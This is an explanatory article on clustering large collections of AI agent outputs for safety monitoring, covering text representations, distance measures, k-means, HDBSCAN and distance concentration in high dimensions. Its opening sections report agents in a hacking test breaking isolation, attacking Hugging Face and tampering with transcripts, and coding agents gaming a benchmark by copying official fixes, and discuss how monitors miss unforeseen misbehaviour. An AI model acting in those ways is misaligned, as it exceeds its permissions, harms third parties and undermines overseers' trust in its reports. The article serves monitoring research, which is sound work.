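# Clustering large collections of AI model outputs for safety monitoring

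## What is clustering of model outputs, and what is it meant to catch?

Clustering of model outputs means using a program to sort a large collection of AI-written texts into groups of similar items, without choosing the groups in advance. Developers, auditors and outside researchers do it because the collections are too large to read in full. A person might read a few hundred chatbot conversations in a week, while a large provider logs millions. With clustering, a reviewer can read a few texts from each group and get some idea of the whole collection. People working on safety hope it will also reveal model behavior that nobody had thought to test for.

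### The monitoring problem

In July 2026 a large number of OpenAI's agents (language models that act through software tools over many steps) were working on a test of hacking skill. They were supposed to be working in isolation from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They counted roughly 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of single agents at work, often many millions of tokens (word pieces) long. Other AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits.

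Wijk and colleagues' methods appendix describes text patterns for sorting the messages and twelve "classifier sweeps" over the transcripts, but no clustering of embeddings. In each sweep, a language model looked for one specified kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. This method works for behaviour that investigators think to specify. They added a sweep for transcript tampering only after follow-up reading turned up examples that an earlier sweep had missed. They also had an agent search all the transcripts for anything interesting, but many of its claims did not hold up when checked.

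Rules, classifiers and language-model judges all share this limit. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) calls checking for known failures supervised monitoring. In unsupervised monitoring, a human reviewer is shown candidate behaviours without any prior definition of misbehaviour and decides what is wrong. In the paper's example, from a coding benchmark, some agents had looked up the official fix in the project's change history instead of working it out. When shown such an action, the judge (Claude Opus 4.6) passed it as routine, and it flagged the problem only when also given the report describing the exploit. A stronger judge may well catch this exploit, but nobody can count on a judge to recognise a category of misbehaviour it has not encountered.

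The same caution applies to reassuring numbers. The trade outlet SecurityBrief reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of coding trajectories in five months, raising about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest level. Those figures include only the behaviour the monitor recognised. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a work on tracing bad behaviour to training data, describes the difficulty: "we often do not know what harmful behaviors to look for".

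### From texts to groups

The first step is to decide what counts as one item. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a security company's system that treats each step of an agent's run (a message, a tool call or a tool's reply) as a separate item. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds agent tests from real use, treats each of its 20,000 sessions as one item. Anthropic's *Clio*, a tool for studying how people use the company's models, does the same with each conversation.

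The choice of what to treat as one item affects what clustering can catch. A single step can isolate one suspicious command, but the step alone may not show whether deleting a file was housekeeping or sabotage. A whole session keeps that context but makes the command harder to notice. *TraceDance* also describes some long sessions only up to the first compaction, the point where software condenses earlier material to make room, so the grouping misses anything an agent does after that. Some misconduct is visible only across many items. Anthropic, for example, found a network of spam accounts in which no individual conversation broke the rules.

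Next, each item becomes a vector, a list of numbers. The oldest recipe counts words. Each word in the collection's vocabulary gets a position in the list, and the entry there is the number of times the text uses it. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words nearly every entry is zero, which makes this a sparse vector. Analysts usually reweight the counts by TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency):

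weight of a word in a text = count in the text × ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets weight ln 1 = 0, and a rare word gets a large weight.

A dense embedding is a list of numbers produced by a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. These lists are shorter than word-count vectors (Zhong and colleagues used 3,072 numbers per item), and almost none of their entries are zero. A good embedding puts sentences containing "delete" and "erase" close together, even though the two words occupy unrelated positions in a word-count vector. The drawback is that the coordinates of a dense embedding don't have labels, while each coordinate of a word-count vector corresponds to a word.

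Then comes a measure of closeness. Three are common:

- Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)². It grows with the length of the texts, since a text pasted twice has a vector twice as long.
- Cosine similarity is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It ignores text length, and for word counts it runs from 0 (no word in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
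- Jaccard similarity ignores counts altogether: the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of words that occur in either.

When every vector has length 1, squared Euclidean distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. With very many dimensions, the distances between vectors can also become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration.

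The k-nearest neighbours of a text are the k items closest to it. A reviewer who has found one bad output can ask for, say, the twenty most like it. Many grouping methods also use nearest neighbours as input.

K-means is the simplest widely used grouping method. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The program picks k starting centres, assigns each item to the closest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The total squared distance from items to their centres never increases from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a poor grouping. K-means also assigns every item to a group, however unusual the item is. In Dar's system, each new step joins the group with the closest existing centre, so a kind of behaviour that first appears after the grouping is made gets the name of an existing group.

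HDBSCAN groups items by density. It measures how crowded each item's surroundings are by the distance to that item's m-th nearest neighbour. It then treats the distance between two items as at least the larger of their two neighbour distances, which moves isolated items further from the rest. The program joins all items into one tree using the shortest of these adjusted distances, then cuts the longest links first. A fragment that still has the minimum number of members counts as a cluster, and smaller fragments count as noise. The analyst does not have to choose the number of clusters, and clusters can have any shape, but many items may end up in no cluster.

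*OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bioinformatics research, used clustering to group failed attempts, for example. Its pipeline embedded a description of each failed attempt and compressed the vectors to five coordinates with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. It then ran the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 60. This produced fifteen clusters containing 54% of the failed attempts, but three of them were set aside because they captured no failure of the agents. The other 46% of attempts belonged to no cluster, which is tolerable when the aim is to catalogue common mistakes. Monitoring is harder because nobody has already separated the failures from the successes, and the interesting items may be the ones that belong to no cluster.

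The last step is to name the groups and read examples from them. A language model usually writes a label for each group based on a sample. For *OmicsBench*, the sample was the eight most central descriptions, plus three from the boundary for contrast. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a tool for diagnosing model failures, pairs failures at a cluster's edge with the nearest cases in which the tested model succeeded, so that the label has to describe what separates them. Dar advises reading examples from the edge of a group as well as its centre, because those at the edge show more clearly when a group mixes different kinds of output.

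### Four outputs worked by hand

Take four short outputs from an office assistant:

- A: "Sure, deleting the server audit log."
- B: "Sorry, not deleting the server audit log."
- C: "Sure, emailing the customer price list."
- D: "Sorry, not emailing the customer price list."

A and B share a topic, but A complies and B refuses. C and D differ in the same way on another topic. Drop "the" and eleven words remain: sure, sorry, not, deleting, server, audit, log, emailing, customer, price, list. In that order the word-count vectors are

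A = (1,0,0,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0)
B = (0,1,1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0)
C = (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1)
D = (0,1,1,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1)

A and B share four words. Their vectors have lengths √5 and √6, so their cosine is 4/√30, or 0.73. The same calculation gives the cosines of the other pairs.

| Pair | In common | Cosine | Jaccard | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | topic | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.73 |
| C, D | topic | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.73 |
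| B, D | refusal | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.83 |
| A, C | compliance | 0.20 | 0.11 | 2.83 |
| A, D | nothing | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |
| B, C | nothing | 0 | 0 | 3.32 |

All three measures put A with B and C with D. Each text's nearest neighbour is the one on the same topic in which the assistant does the opposite. A reviewer who opens the audit-log group, under a label such as "deleting server logs", finds one assistant that wiped the log and one that declined to.

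If we keep only the words "sure", "sorry" and "not", A and C become identical, with cosine 1, and so do B and D, while every other pair falls to 0. The groups are now compliance and refusal, and the audit log no longer affects them. Neither grouping is wrong, because which outputs count as similar depends on the representation we choose.

TF-IDF changes nothing here because each word occurs in exactly two of the four texts, but it usually would in a realistic collection. If 500 of 1,000 outputs contain "sorry" and five contain "audit", the weights are ln 2 = 0.69 and ln 200 = 5.30. A shared word adds the square of its weight to the cosine's numerator, so a shared "audit" counts about 58 times as much as a shared "sorry". TF-IDF therefore gives topic more weight than any behaviour that a model expresses in common words.

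The example also shows that the groups k-means finds can depend on which texts serve as starting centres. With k = 2 and the full eleven-word vectors, starting from A and C produces the topic groups, with a total squared distance of 3. If the program starts from A and B, C joins A and D joins B, which produces the compliance and refusal groups, with a total of 8. K-means tries to minimise this total, so the second result is much worse, but the program stops there because every text is already closer to its own group's centre (squared distance 2) than to the other centre (squared distance 5). Two of the six possible starting pairs end this way. Analysts therefore run k-means several times and keep the run with the lowest total, which in this case would discard the split by behaviour.

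### What monitoring asks of a grouping

Clustering has to isolate small groups. In one case Zhong and colleagues examined, the telltale command appeared in 79 of 4,006 actions, about 2%, and real misconduct can be far rarer. OpenAI's monitor reportedly raised alerts on at most one trajectory in ten thousand. Suppose a million agent steps fall into 30 equal groups and one group contains 79 bad steps. A random sample of 20 steps from that group has about a 5% chance of including even one bad step. A minimum cluster size can also hide rare behaviour, and so can privacy rules such as Anthropic's, which withhold groups with too few users or conversations to protect individuals.

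The groups should also reflect both behaviour and topic. Without topic, helping with a cake recipe and helping with malware would look like the same behaviour. But clusters of raw text tend to follow topic, and Zhong and colleagues warn that agents' actions can cluster by the codebase the agent was working on rather than by what it was trying to do. One way to avoid this is to cluster without the text. *FailureScope* (2026), a study of language models' weaknesses, represented each task by which models failed on it and got more coherent groups of failures than from the tasks' wording. This method is rarely possible in live monitoring, because it requires many models to attempt the same tasks.

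A cluster that disappears when the analysis is repeated is a poor basis for an accusation, or for a claim that some behaviour is becoming more common. *FailureScope* found 25 clusters in its main run and 23 in a repeat, and attributes the difference to the random seed. A difference of two clusters hardly matters for an overview, but it matters a great deal if a monitoring conclusion depends on one of them.

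Reviewers use the names of groups to decide which ones to open, so a vague name can make them miss a group, just as poor clustering can. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how pairs of agents fail to cooperate, barred the naming model from using words such as "verification", "communicate" and "share", which would have fitted almost any of its clusters. Such a ban makes names specific, but they may still not describe the whole group, particularly when the model has seen only items near the centre.

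Finally, clustering takes computing and people's time. Dar rates embeddings as needing little computing per step, and they only have to be computed once. It rates a generative model's judgement as needing much more, with a new run every time the categories change. These rankings are a builder's judgement rather than measurements, though the order is plausible. Reading time is harder to reduce, because finer groups catch smaller things but leave more groups to inspect. If people read 20 texts per group, they have to read 600 texts for 30 groups and 60,000 for 3,000 groups.

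## Do distances stop telling texts apart in many dimensions?

Clustering and nearest-neighbour search both need some texts to be clearly closer together than others. Distance concentration would shrink that difference. Dense embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so anyone clustering them has reason to ask whether distances still separate similar texts from dissimilar ones.

### The theorem and its converse

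Most of the discussion goes back to a theorem that Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved in 1999. Draw a query point (the item whose neighbours we want) and n data points, all independently. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point, D_min the smallest of the n distances and D_max the largest. The theorem depends on the relative variance of the distances:

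relative variance = Var(D) / (mean of D)²

If the relative variance goes to zero as the number of dimensions grows, then for every ε > 0, however small,

P(D_max ≤ (1 + ε) × D_min) → 1

With enough dimensions, the farthest point is almost certainly less than 1% farther away than the nearest, and with even more dimensions, less than 0.1% farther. The theorem also holds for any fixed power of the distance, including the square, which is easier to calculate with.

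The proof starts by dividing every distance by the mean distance. The scaled distances have mean 1 and variance equal to the relative variance, so as the relative variance shrinks, each scaled distance is increasingly likely to be close to 1. Since n is fixed, the smallest and largest both approach 1, and so does their ratio. In a log collection, the number of dimensions is fixed and the number of texts grows, so the theorem is only a guide to how the distances behave.

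Beyer and colleagues showed that many kinds of data meet the condition, including data with independent coordinates and some with correlated ones, such as a chain in which each coordinate is half the previous one plus fresh noise. In their simulations, the difference between the nearest and farthest points could blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They also gave two exceptions. If all coordinates are copies of a single one, the points lie on a line, and adding more copies does not blur the difference. An exact copy of the query also remains easy to find, because its distance is zero in any number of dimensions.

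In 2009 Durrant and Kabán proved the theorem's converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest can approach 1 only if the relative variance goes to zero, provided the sample is large enough for the mean to lie between the smallest and largest values. A relative variance that stays above zero therefore guarantees that some contrast survives. Later authors call a search problem stable when contrast survives and unstable when it disappears.

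### Independent Gaussian points

In the standard example of concentration, x and y are two points in d dimensions whose coordinates are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. Each difference xᵢ − yᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8.
2. D² is the sum of d such squares, so it has mean 2d and variance 8d.
3. A small change in D² changes D by that amount divided by 2D. The standard deviation of D is therefore about √(8d) / (2√(2d)) = 1.

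The mean distance is about √(2d) and its variance tends to 1 as d grows, so the relative variance is about 1/(2d). The table gives the exact values, rounded.

| Dimensions d | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Relative variance | Standard deviation as share of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.26 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 42% |
| 100 | 14.1 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | 7.1% |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.7% |

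The approximation is rough for d = 3, where √(2d) is 2.45, and good for larger d. A thousand independent distances typically span about 3.2 standard deviations on either side of the mean. In 100 dimensions they run from roughly 11 to 17, so the largest is about 1.6 times the smallest. In 10,000 dimensions they run from roughly 138 to 145, and the ratio is about 1.05. The ratio falls because the distances grow while their spread stays the same.

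### Two groups that stay apart

Clustering can still work when contrast is low. Suppose a collection in 10,000 dimensions contains two groups whose centres are √1,500, or about 38.7, apart. Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normal with variance 1, as before.

For two texts in the same group, D² averages 20,000, which gives a typical distance of 141.4. For two texts in different groups, D² also includes the squared distance between the group centres, so it averages 21,500 and the typical distance is 146.6. Texts in different groups are therefore typically only 3.7% farther apart than texts in the same group.

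The gap of 1,500 is large compared with the scatter in D². Within a group, D² has a standard deviation of √80,000 = 283. Between groups, the variance rises by 8 × 1,500 to 92,000, which gives a standard deviation of 303. The gap is therefore 5.3 within-group standard deviations, or 4.9 between-group ones. If we draw a text, another member of its group and an outsider at random, the outsider is closer only about once in 55,000 draws. With 1,000 texts in each group, the nearest member of a text's own group typically has a D² of about 19,200 and the nearest outsider about 20,700. K-means can separate the groups even more easily once it has found their centres, because each text varies with a standard deviation of 1 along the line that joins them, and the midpoint is 19 standard deviations from either centre.

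The example assumes round groups of equal width, independent noise and, most importantly, centres that are far enough apart. Two kinds of model output may not be that far apart. If the centres were √300 apart, the average distances within and between groups would differ by about one standard deviation, and a text would be closer to a given member of the other group than to a given member of its own about one time in five.

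Extra dimensions can make groups easier or harder to tell apart, depending on what they contain. In the example, each coordinate adds 0.15 on average to the squared distance between the centres. If every added coordinate contributes as much, the gap grows in proportion to d, while the scatter grows only with √d. If the added coordinates contain only noise, the scatter still grows but the gap stays at 1,500. The next table gives the gap in units of the within-group standard deviation, √(8d).

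| Dimensions d | Every coordinate contributes 0.15 | Total fixed at 1,500, the rest noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 53 | 0.53 |

In the middle column, the typical distance between groups is 3.7% longer than the typical distance within them on every row. The relative variance never reaches zero, so the search is stable in the technical sense, yet neighbours are unreliable at 100 dimensions and almost always correct at a million. Whether neighbours can be trusted depends on both the size of the contrast and how much the distances scatter around their averages.

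Which coordinates count as noise depends on what the reviewer wants to find. If the reviewer is looking for sabotage across many topics, coordinates that encode topic are noise, because they add distance between texts that belong in the same cluster.

Concentration is a bigger problem when searching for a single nearest neighbour. In the two-group example, all members of a text's own group are at nearly the same distance from it, so which one is nearest is largely chance. Beyer and colleagues concluded that a query that falls in a cluster should return the whole cluster. Ting and Zhu (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, add that a query belonging to no cluster has no meaningful nearest neighbour. This matters in monitoring because a search will still return a closest match for an output that resembles nothing else in the logs.

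Ting and Zhu propose replacing distance with a measure that repeatedly divides the space into cells around a random sample of the data and counts how often two points fall into the same cell. They report that it finds single nearest neighbours where ordinary distances fail. Their proof shows only that two different points are unlikely to share a cell in every division, which is a weaker property than ranking texts by how similar they are in meaning.

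### Why real text is not independent noise

The Gaussian derivation relied on independence to add up the variances of the separate coordinates. Without independence, the variance of D² also includes a covariance for each of the roughly d² pairs of coordinates. The relative variance divides this variance by the square of the mean, which also grows like d². If the coordinates are independent, the numerator has only d nonzero terms and the ratio shrinks like 1/d. If a fixed share of all pairs vary together, the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate and the relative variance levels off above zero. Durrant and Kabán point out that a chain in which each coordinate depends mainly on its neighbour has too few correlated pairs to prevent concentration.

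Many pairs of dimensions are correlated in text data. A message about server maintenance is likely to contain "server", "log" and "restart" together, and its language or format affects many more words. One property of a text can also shift many coordinates of a dense embedding.

Durrant and Kabán worked out what this does to contrast in a simple model. Each coordinate is a multiple of one hidden factor plus independent noise. If the factor is normally distributed, their formula for the relative variance of the squared distances reduces to

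2 / (1 + r)²

where r is the total noise variance divided by the total variance that comes from the factor. With equal amounts of noise and signal the relative variance settles at 0.5, and with nine times as much noise at 0.02, no matter how many coordinates there are. It goes to zero only if r keeps growing, which happens when most of the new coordinates contain noise and nothing of the factor.

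Intrinsic dimension is another way to describe the same structure. It is the number of directions in which the data really vary, and it can be far lower than the number of coordinates. Points along a straight line have intrinsic dimension 1 even if each point is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers use several definitions. A simple one, for normally distributed data with variances λ₁, λ₂, ... along perpendicular directions, is

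effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The Gaussian derivation still applies with the effective dimension in place of d, so the relative variance of the distances is about 1 / (2 × effective dimension). If 30 of 3,072 directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001, the effective dimension is 36 and the standard deviation of the distances is about 12% of their mean. If all 3,072 directions had equal variance, it would be 1.3%.

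But this protection depends on the minor directions having very little variance. If the variance of each of the 3,042 minor directions rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the effective dimension rises to about 1,850. Each minor direction then has a tenth of the variance of a major one, but together they contribute about ten times as much to the squared distance as the major directions do.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data, which is better than the theorem of 1999 might suggest. Ting and Zhu mention low intrinsic dimension as one possible reason. In general, the number of examples such a classifier needs can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. For randomly projected data, *A New Look at Nearest Neighbours* (2016) relates that growth instead to the complexity of the region the data occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

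But data can also keep their contrast when their intrinsic dimension is high. Durrant and Kabán simulated data in which the number of hidden factors grew with the number of coordinates. The factors' weights were all positive, so every coordinate was correlated with every other, and the distances did not concentrate. When they assumed independent factors with perpendicular sets of weights, which removes most of the correlation, the distances concentrated.

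### What measurements on dense embeddings show

In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2026) measured contrast on real embeddings from ColBERT, a search model that gives each token of a text its own vector. They computed the ratio of farthest to nearest distance for every query vector in five English search collections and reported the smallest ratio for each collection. These minimums ranged from 1.91 on NFCorpus to 2.59 on TREC-COVID. A million independent random directions in 768 dimensions, the size they give for ColBERT, would produce a ratio of only about 1.2, so the independence model describes these vectors badly.

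However, the ratio depends on only two points, so a single very close match is enough to make it large. It is also calculated from token vectors, while clustering usually needs one vector per text or one distance per pair of texts. Lakshman and colleagues compared two ways of calculating distances between texts from their token vectors, using part of MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. Chamfer distance finds the closest document token to each query token and adds up those distances. The other method averages the distances between all pairs of tokens. Chamfer distance preserved far more contrast than averaging, which can mix a few close matches with many irrelevant pairs. Good contrast between tokens therefore does not guarantee good contrast between whole texts.

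Lakshman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Razzhigaev and colleagues, which put the intrinsic dimension of embeddings from transformers (the standard design of language models) between 20 and 60 over the course of training. They also cite values of 12 to 19 for image embeddings with 128 to 512 coordinates. The problem remains even though these values are far below the number of coordinates. In a test with independent Gaussian data, fast search methods already missed true neighbours at 32 dimensions. Lakshman and colleagues also caution that intrinsic dimension may not stay this low as embeddings grow to tens of thousands of coordinates.

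In many dense embeddings, the cosine similarities of most pairs of texts fall in a narrow band well above zero, even when the texts are unrelated. This happens when all vectors share a common component and so point in roughly the same direction. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) cites 2019 work by Ethayarajh that found this uneven spread of directions in the word representations of transformer models. In one of Lopez Fune's simulations, the coordinates are independent random counts with mean 3 and variance 3. The product of two unrelated coordinates averages 9 and the square of one coordinate averages 12, so any two unrelated vectors have a cosine near 9/12 = 0.75.

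Cosines can fall in a narrow band even when distances are not concentrated. Subtracting the average vector from every text can move the cosines from around 0.75 to around 0 without changing the Euclidean distances. A narrow band can also hide considerable differences in distance. For vectors of length 1, cosines of 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to squared distances of 0.6 and 0.2, so one text is about 1.7 times as far away as the other. A narrow band is mainly a problem for fixed thresholds. A rule such as "treat everything above 0.8 as a match" may select near-duplicates with one embedding model and half the collection with another.

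### Two readings of synthetic data

Lopez Fune is much more pessimistic about retrieval than Lakshman and colleagues. Lopez Fune generated sets of 500 random points in 2 to 10,000 dimensions from seven distributions, including normal, skewed, heavy-tailed and sparse ones. As the dimension rose, the standard deviation of the cosines fell roughly as 1/√d, and the gap between the best match and the other candidates narrowed. Small disturbances changed the lists of neighbours more often, and a few points (hubs) increasingly dominated those lists. The share of successful searches in a simplified retrieval test also fell. After standardisation, the cosines from all seven distributions behaved almost identically beyond about 100 dimensions. Lopez Fune concludes that loss of contrast is intrinsic to high-dimensional representations rather than an artefact of particular data.

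That conclusion is too broad. The main simulations draw their points independently from one distribution, so no point is related to any other. Which point is nearest is a matter of chance, whether there are 3 dimensions or 10,000, and no useful information is lost when a disturbance makes a different point the nearest. In the two-group example, which also has 10,000 dimensions and low contrast, a point's nearest neighbours almost always come from its own group.

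The shrinking spread of cosines can make related texts easier to distinguish from unrelated ones. Between independent random directions in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A related text with a cosine of 0.3 would be about 17 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, compared with only 3 in 100 dimensions. Lopez Fune acknowledges in the limitations section that structure in real embeddings may weaken or strengthen the effects.

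The simulations are more convincing as evidence that the order of near-ties is unreliable. A reviewer might ask for the twenty outputs most similar to a known bad one. If hundreds of outputs in the same group are almost equally distant from it, a small change in wording may replace many of the twenty. The list can still come entirely from the right group, but its order is not a reliable ranking of severity or resemblance.

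The more optimistic case also relies partly on synthetic data. Lakshman and colleagues tested two common fast search methods, HNSW and IVF, on a million vectors and 1,000 queries. HNSW follows links between nearby points, and IVF divides the data into regions and searches only some of them. As the dimension rose, both methods found fewer of the true ten nearest neighbours among independent Gaussian vectors, but kept finding them when the vectors belonged to five clusters. Lakshman and colleagues assumed those clusters, just as Lopez Fune assumed independent points. Their experiment shows that clustered data can keep search reliable, but not that agent logs are clustered or that any clusters in them correspond to behaviour.

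Stability can also arise for reasons unrelated to the texts' content. Lakshman and colleagues prove that a search becomes stable if it adds a large enough penalty to the distance of every item that fails a filter, such as a date range. In their simulation, distances were at most 2 and a penalty of 8.1 was enough. The penalty moves the items that fail the filter far away, which makes the ratio of farthest to nearest distance large, but it doesn't change the order of the items that pass. Their theorem on sparse vectors likewise gives conditions under which contrast remains, but doesn't show whether that contrast is useful.

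Synthetic data are good for testing general claims because the experimenter knows which points belong together and can change one thing at a time. A single well-separated example refutes the claim that many dimensions always make distances useless. But no simulation can establish whether distances remain useful in a given collection of model outputs. The ColBERT measurements are the most direct evidence, and they support the view that distances still tell texts apart, although they come from search collections rather than AI agent logs.

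Beyer and colleagues recommended sampling typical queries to check whether near and far points separate, and anyone with a collection can do this. A sample of 1,000 texts gives about 500,000 pairs, enough to estimate the relative variance of the distances. It helps to repeat the calculation after shuffling each coordinate separately across the texts, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. If the original relative variance is much higher than the shuffled one, the independent-coordinate model does not fit the collection. This comparison does not show whether the extra contrast comes from behaviour, topic or file format, so someone still has to read pairs of texts that are close together and pairs that are far apart.

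## Are sparse text vectors more exposed than dense ones?

Sparse vectors can produce many tied distances, a problem that dense embeddings largely avoid. Nearly every entry of a sparse vector is zero, so two texts can easily have no non-zero entry in common. Their cosine similarity is then exactly 0, and if both vectors have length 1, the distance between them is exactly √2, whatever the texts are about. A large collection can contain millions of such pairs, and only pairs that share a non-zero entry help a clustering method group the texts.

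### Ties and empty overlap

Take three short reports from an agent:

- E: "Deleted old backups."
- F: "Erased stale archives."
- G: "Booked flight tickets."

No two of E, F and G share a word, so the cosine similarity between any two of their word-count vectors is 0. E and F describe nearly the same action, but E is as far from F as it is from G. A program looking for E's nearest neighbour has to break the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as file order.

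A dense embedding would probably put E closer to F. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) shows why in an idealised model, where each text's words come from a mixture of topics and its embedding combines the embeddings of those words. The distance between two texts then depends only on their topic mixtures, so E and F could have almost the same embedding without sharing a word. But differences in wording outside the topics don't affect the distance, and those could include the difference between complying and refusing.

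The opposite problem is overlap that carries no information. Suppose the agent opens every report with "I have now completed the task." Each report now has nine words, six of them common to all, so every pair is tied again, this time at a cosine of 6/9, or 0.67. If another agent writes "Deleted backups", its cosine with the longer version of E is only 2/√18, or 0.47, so E is closer to a flight booking than to a report of the same deletion.

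TF-IDF weighting corrects this fault. Suppose 990 of 1,000 reports contain the opening sentence, and every other word occurs in ten reports. Each word in the opening sentence then gets a weight of ln(1,000/990) ≈ 0.01, and every other word gets a weight of ln(1,000/10) ≈ 4.6.

| Pair | Cosine, plain counts | Cosine, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| E and G, both with the opening sentence | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| E with the opening sentence, and "Deleted backups" | 0.47 | 0.82 |
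| E and F, both with the opening sentence | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The last row shows the limit of TF-IDF. It removes misleading overlap but can't add overlap that is missing, so E and F again look unrelated.

TF-IDF also gives its largest weights to words that occur only once, and agent logs contain many of these, such as session numbers, hashes and timestamps. These words can't match anything in another output, but they make the vector longer. Adding two of them to E, each with weight ln 1,000 = 6.9, would cut all of E's cosines by more than a third. Analysts often drop very rare words for this reason, but in monitoring, a rare word may be the telltale command.

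Ties affect the two main clustering methods differently. In k-means, the squared distance from a text to a centre with which it shares no entry is 1 plus the squared length of the centre. The centre is the average of the group's texts, so it is shorter when they are less similar, and close to zero when the group contains many unrelated texts. A text that matches nothing therefore joins the most mixed group, where a reviewer is least likely to notice it. In HDBSCAN, if m or fewer outputs share vocabulary only with one another, the distance from each to its m-th nearest neighbour is √2, so the method treats them as isolated even if they are almost identical.

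### Learned sparse vectors

SPLADE, a family of search models, adds words to a text's vector so that texts with different wording can overlap. For each token in the text, a neural network scores every entry in its vocabulary. SPLADE sets negative scores to zero, takes the logarithm of 1 plus the score, and usually keeps the highest value that each entry reaches anywhere in the text. The result is a sparse vector with labelled entries, some for words the text does not contain. If SPLADE added "erased" and "archives" to E and "deleted" and "backups" to F, and all entries had equal weight, the two vectors would share four of their five entries and their cosine would rise from 0 to 0.8.

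Training also has to keep the vectors sparse. The usual penalty averages each entry's weight over a batch of texts, squares the averages and adds them up. One entry averaging 0.4 adds 0.16 to the penalty, while four entries averaging 0.1 each add 0.04 in total, so the penalty discourages entries that are active in many texts.

*Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) reviews earlier findings that SPLADE models expand many documents with the same small set of stopwords. For the query "androgen receptor define", one model added "is" with weight 70, a comma with 68 and "the" with 56. These shared words seem similar to an opening sentence that an agent repeats across its outputs, except that they may carry useful information. In one of the earlier studies, SPLADE models restricted to subsets of the vocabulary still beat a standard word-matching method on the MS MARCO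 web passages. The researchers concluded that SPLADE can store useful signals in seemingly meaningless words.

Down-weighting common entries could therefore remove information as well as filler, and a reviewer can't tell from the labels which is being removed. In tests by Polyakov and colleagues, the odd entries helped mainly on the kind of data the model was trained on and much less on other collections. Agent logs are very different from web passages, so entries that look like filler there are more likely to carry no information.

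### The theorem on heavy entries

Lakshman and colleagues tried to prove that search over sparse vectors can keep its contrast in any number of dimensions. Their theorem covers several kinds of distance. For Euclidean distance between non-negative vectors of length 1, the squares of a vector's entries add up to 1, so each square can serve as that entry's share of the vector. The theorem has three conditions, for a query and a document in m dimensions:

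- (a) Concentration of importance: the κ largest entries of every query hold at least a share α of it. The Rκ largest entries of a document do the same with probability at least ρ. Neither κ nor R grows with m.
- (b) Overlap of importance: with probability at least π, the top κ entries of query and document overlap substantially. For each shared top entry, take the smaller of its two shares. The sum must be at least γ.
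- (c) No single coordinate is among a text's top entries with probability above τ/m, where τ is a constant.

Two quantities then decide the matter:

X = √(2 − 2γ)

Y = ρ√2 / (1 − π) × (√α − √(1 − α))

X is an upper bound on the average distance between overlapping pairs, and Y is meant as a lower bound for the remaining pairs. Under the theorem, if Y is greater than X, the relative variance of the distances is at least (π/4)(Y − X)² in the limit of many dimensions.

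To test this, Lakshman and colleagues generated sparse vectors with α = 0.83, γ = 0.2 and π = 0.5. The generator drew the important dimensions from a Zipf-shaped distribution, in which a few dimensions appear often and most are rare, and pulled them towards a common region. Vectors with both concentration and overlap kept their contrast as the dimension grew, but those with only one of the two lost it, including strongly concentrated vectors whose top entries seldom overlapped.

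The margin in the formula is narrow. With these values, X is 1.265 and Y is 1.411, even if every document meets the concentration condition (ρ = 1). The guaranteed relative variance is 0.0027. If α fell below 0.80, or ρ below about 0.90, Y would no longer exceed X and the theorem would give no guarantee. If α rose above about 0.831, Y would exceed √2, which is impossible for an average distance because two non-negative vectors of length 1 are at most √2 apart.

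The impossible value points to a contradiction between conditions (b) and (c). When query and document are independent, as the proof assumes, the chance that a given coordinate is a top entry of both is at most (τ/m)². Summing over m coordinates gives an expected overlap of at most τ²/m entries, so the probability of any overlap is also at most τ²/m. This bound goes to zero as m grows, but condition (b) requires the probability to stay above π, so the two conditions can both hold only up to m = τ²/π. If each text has 24 top entries, spread evenly over the coordinates, and π is 0.5, the limit is 1,152 dimensions, while SPLADE vectors have 30,522.

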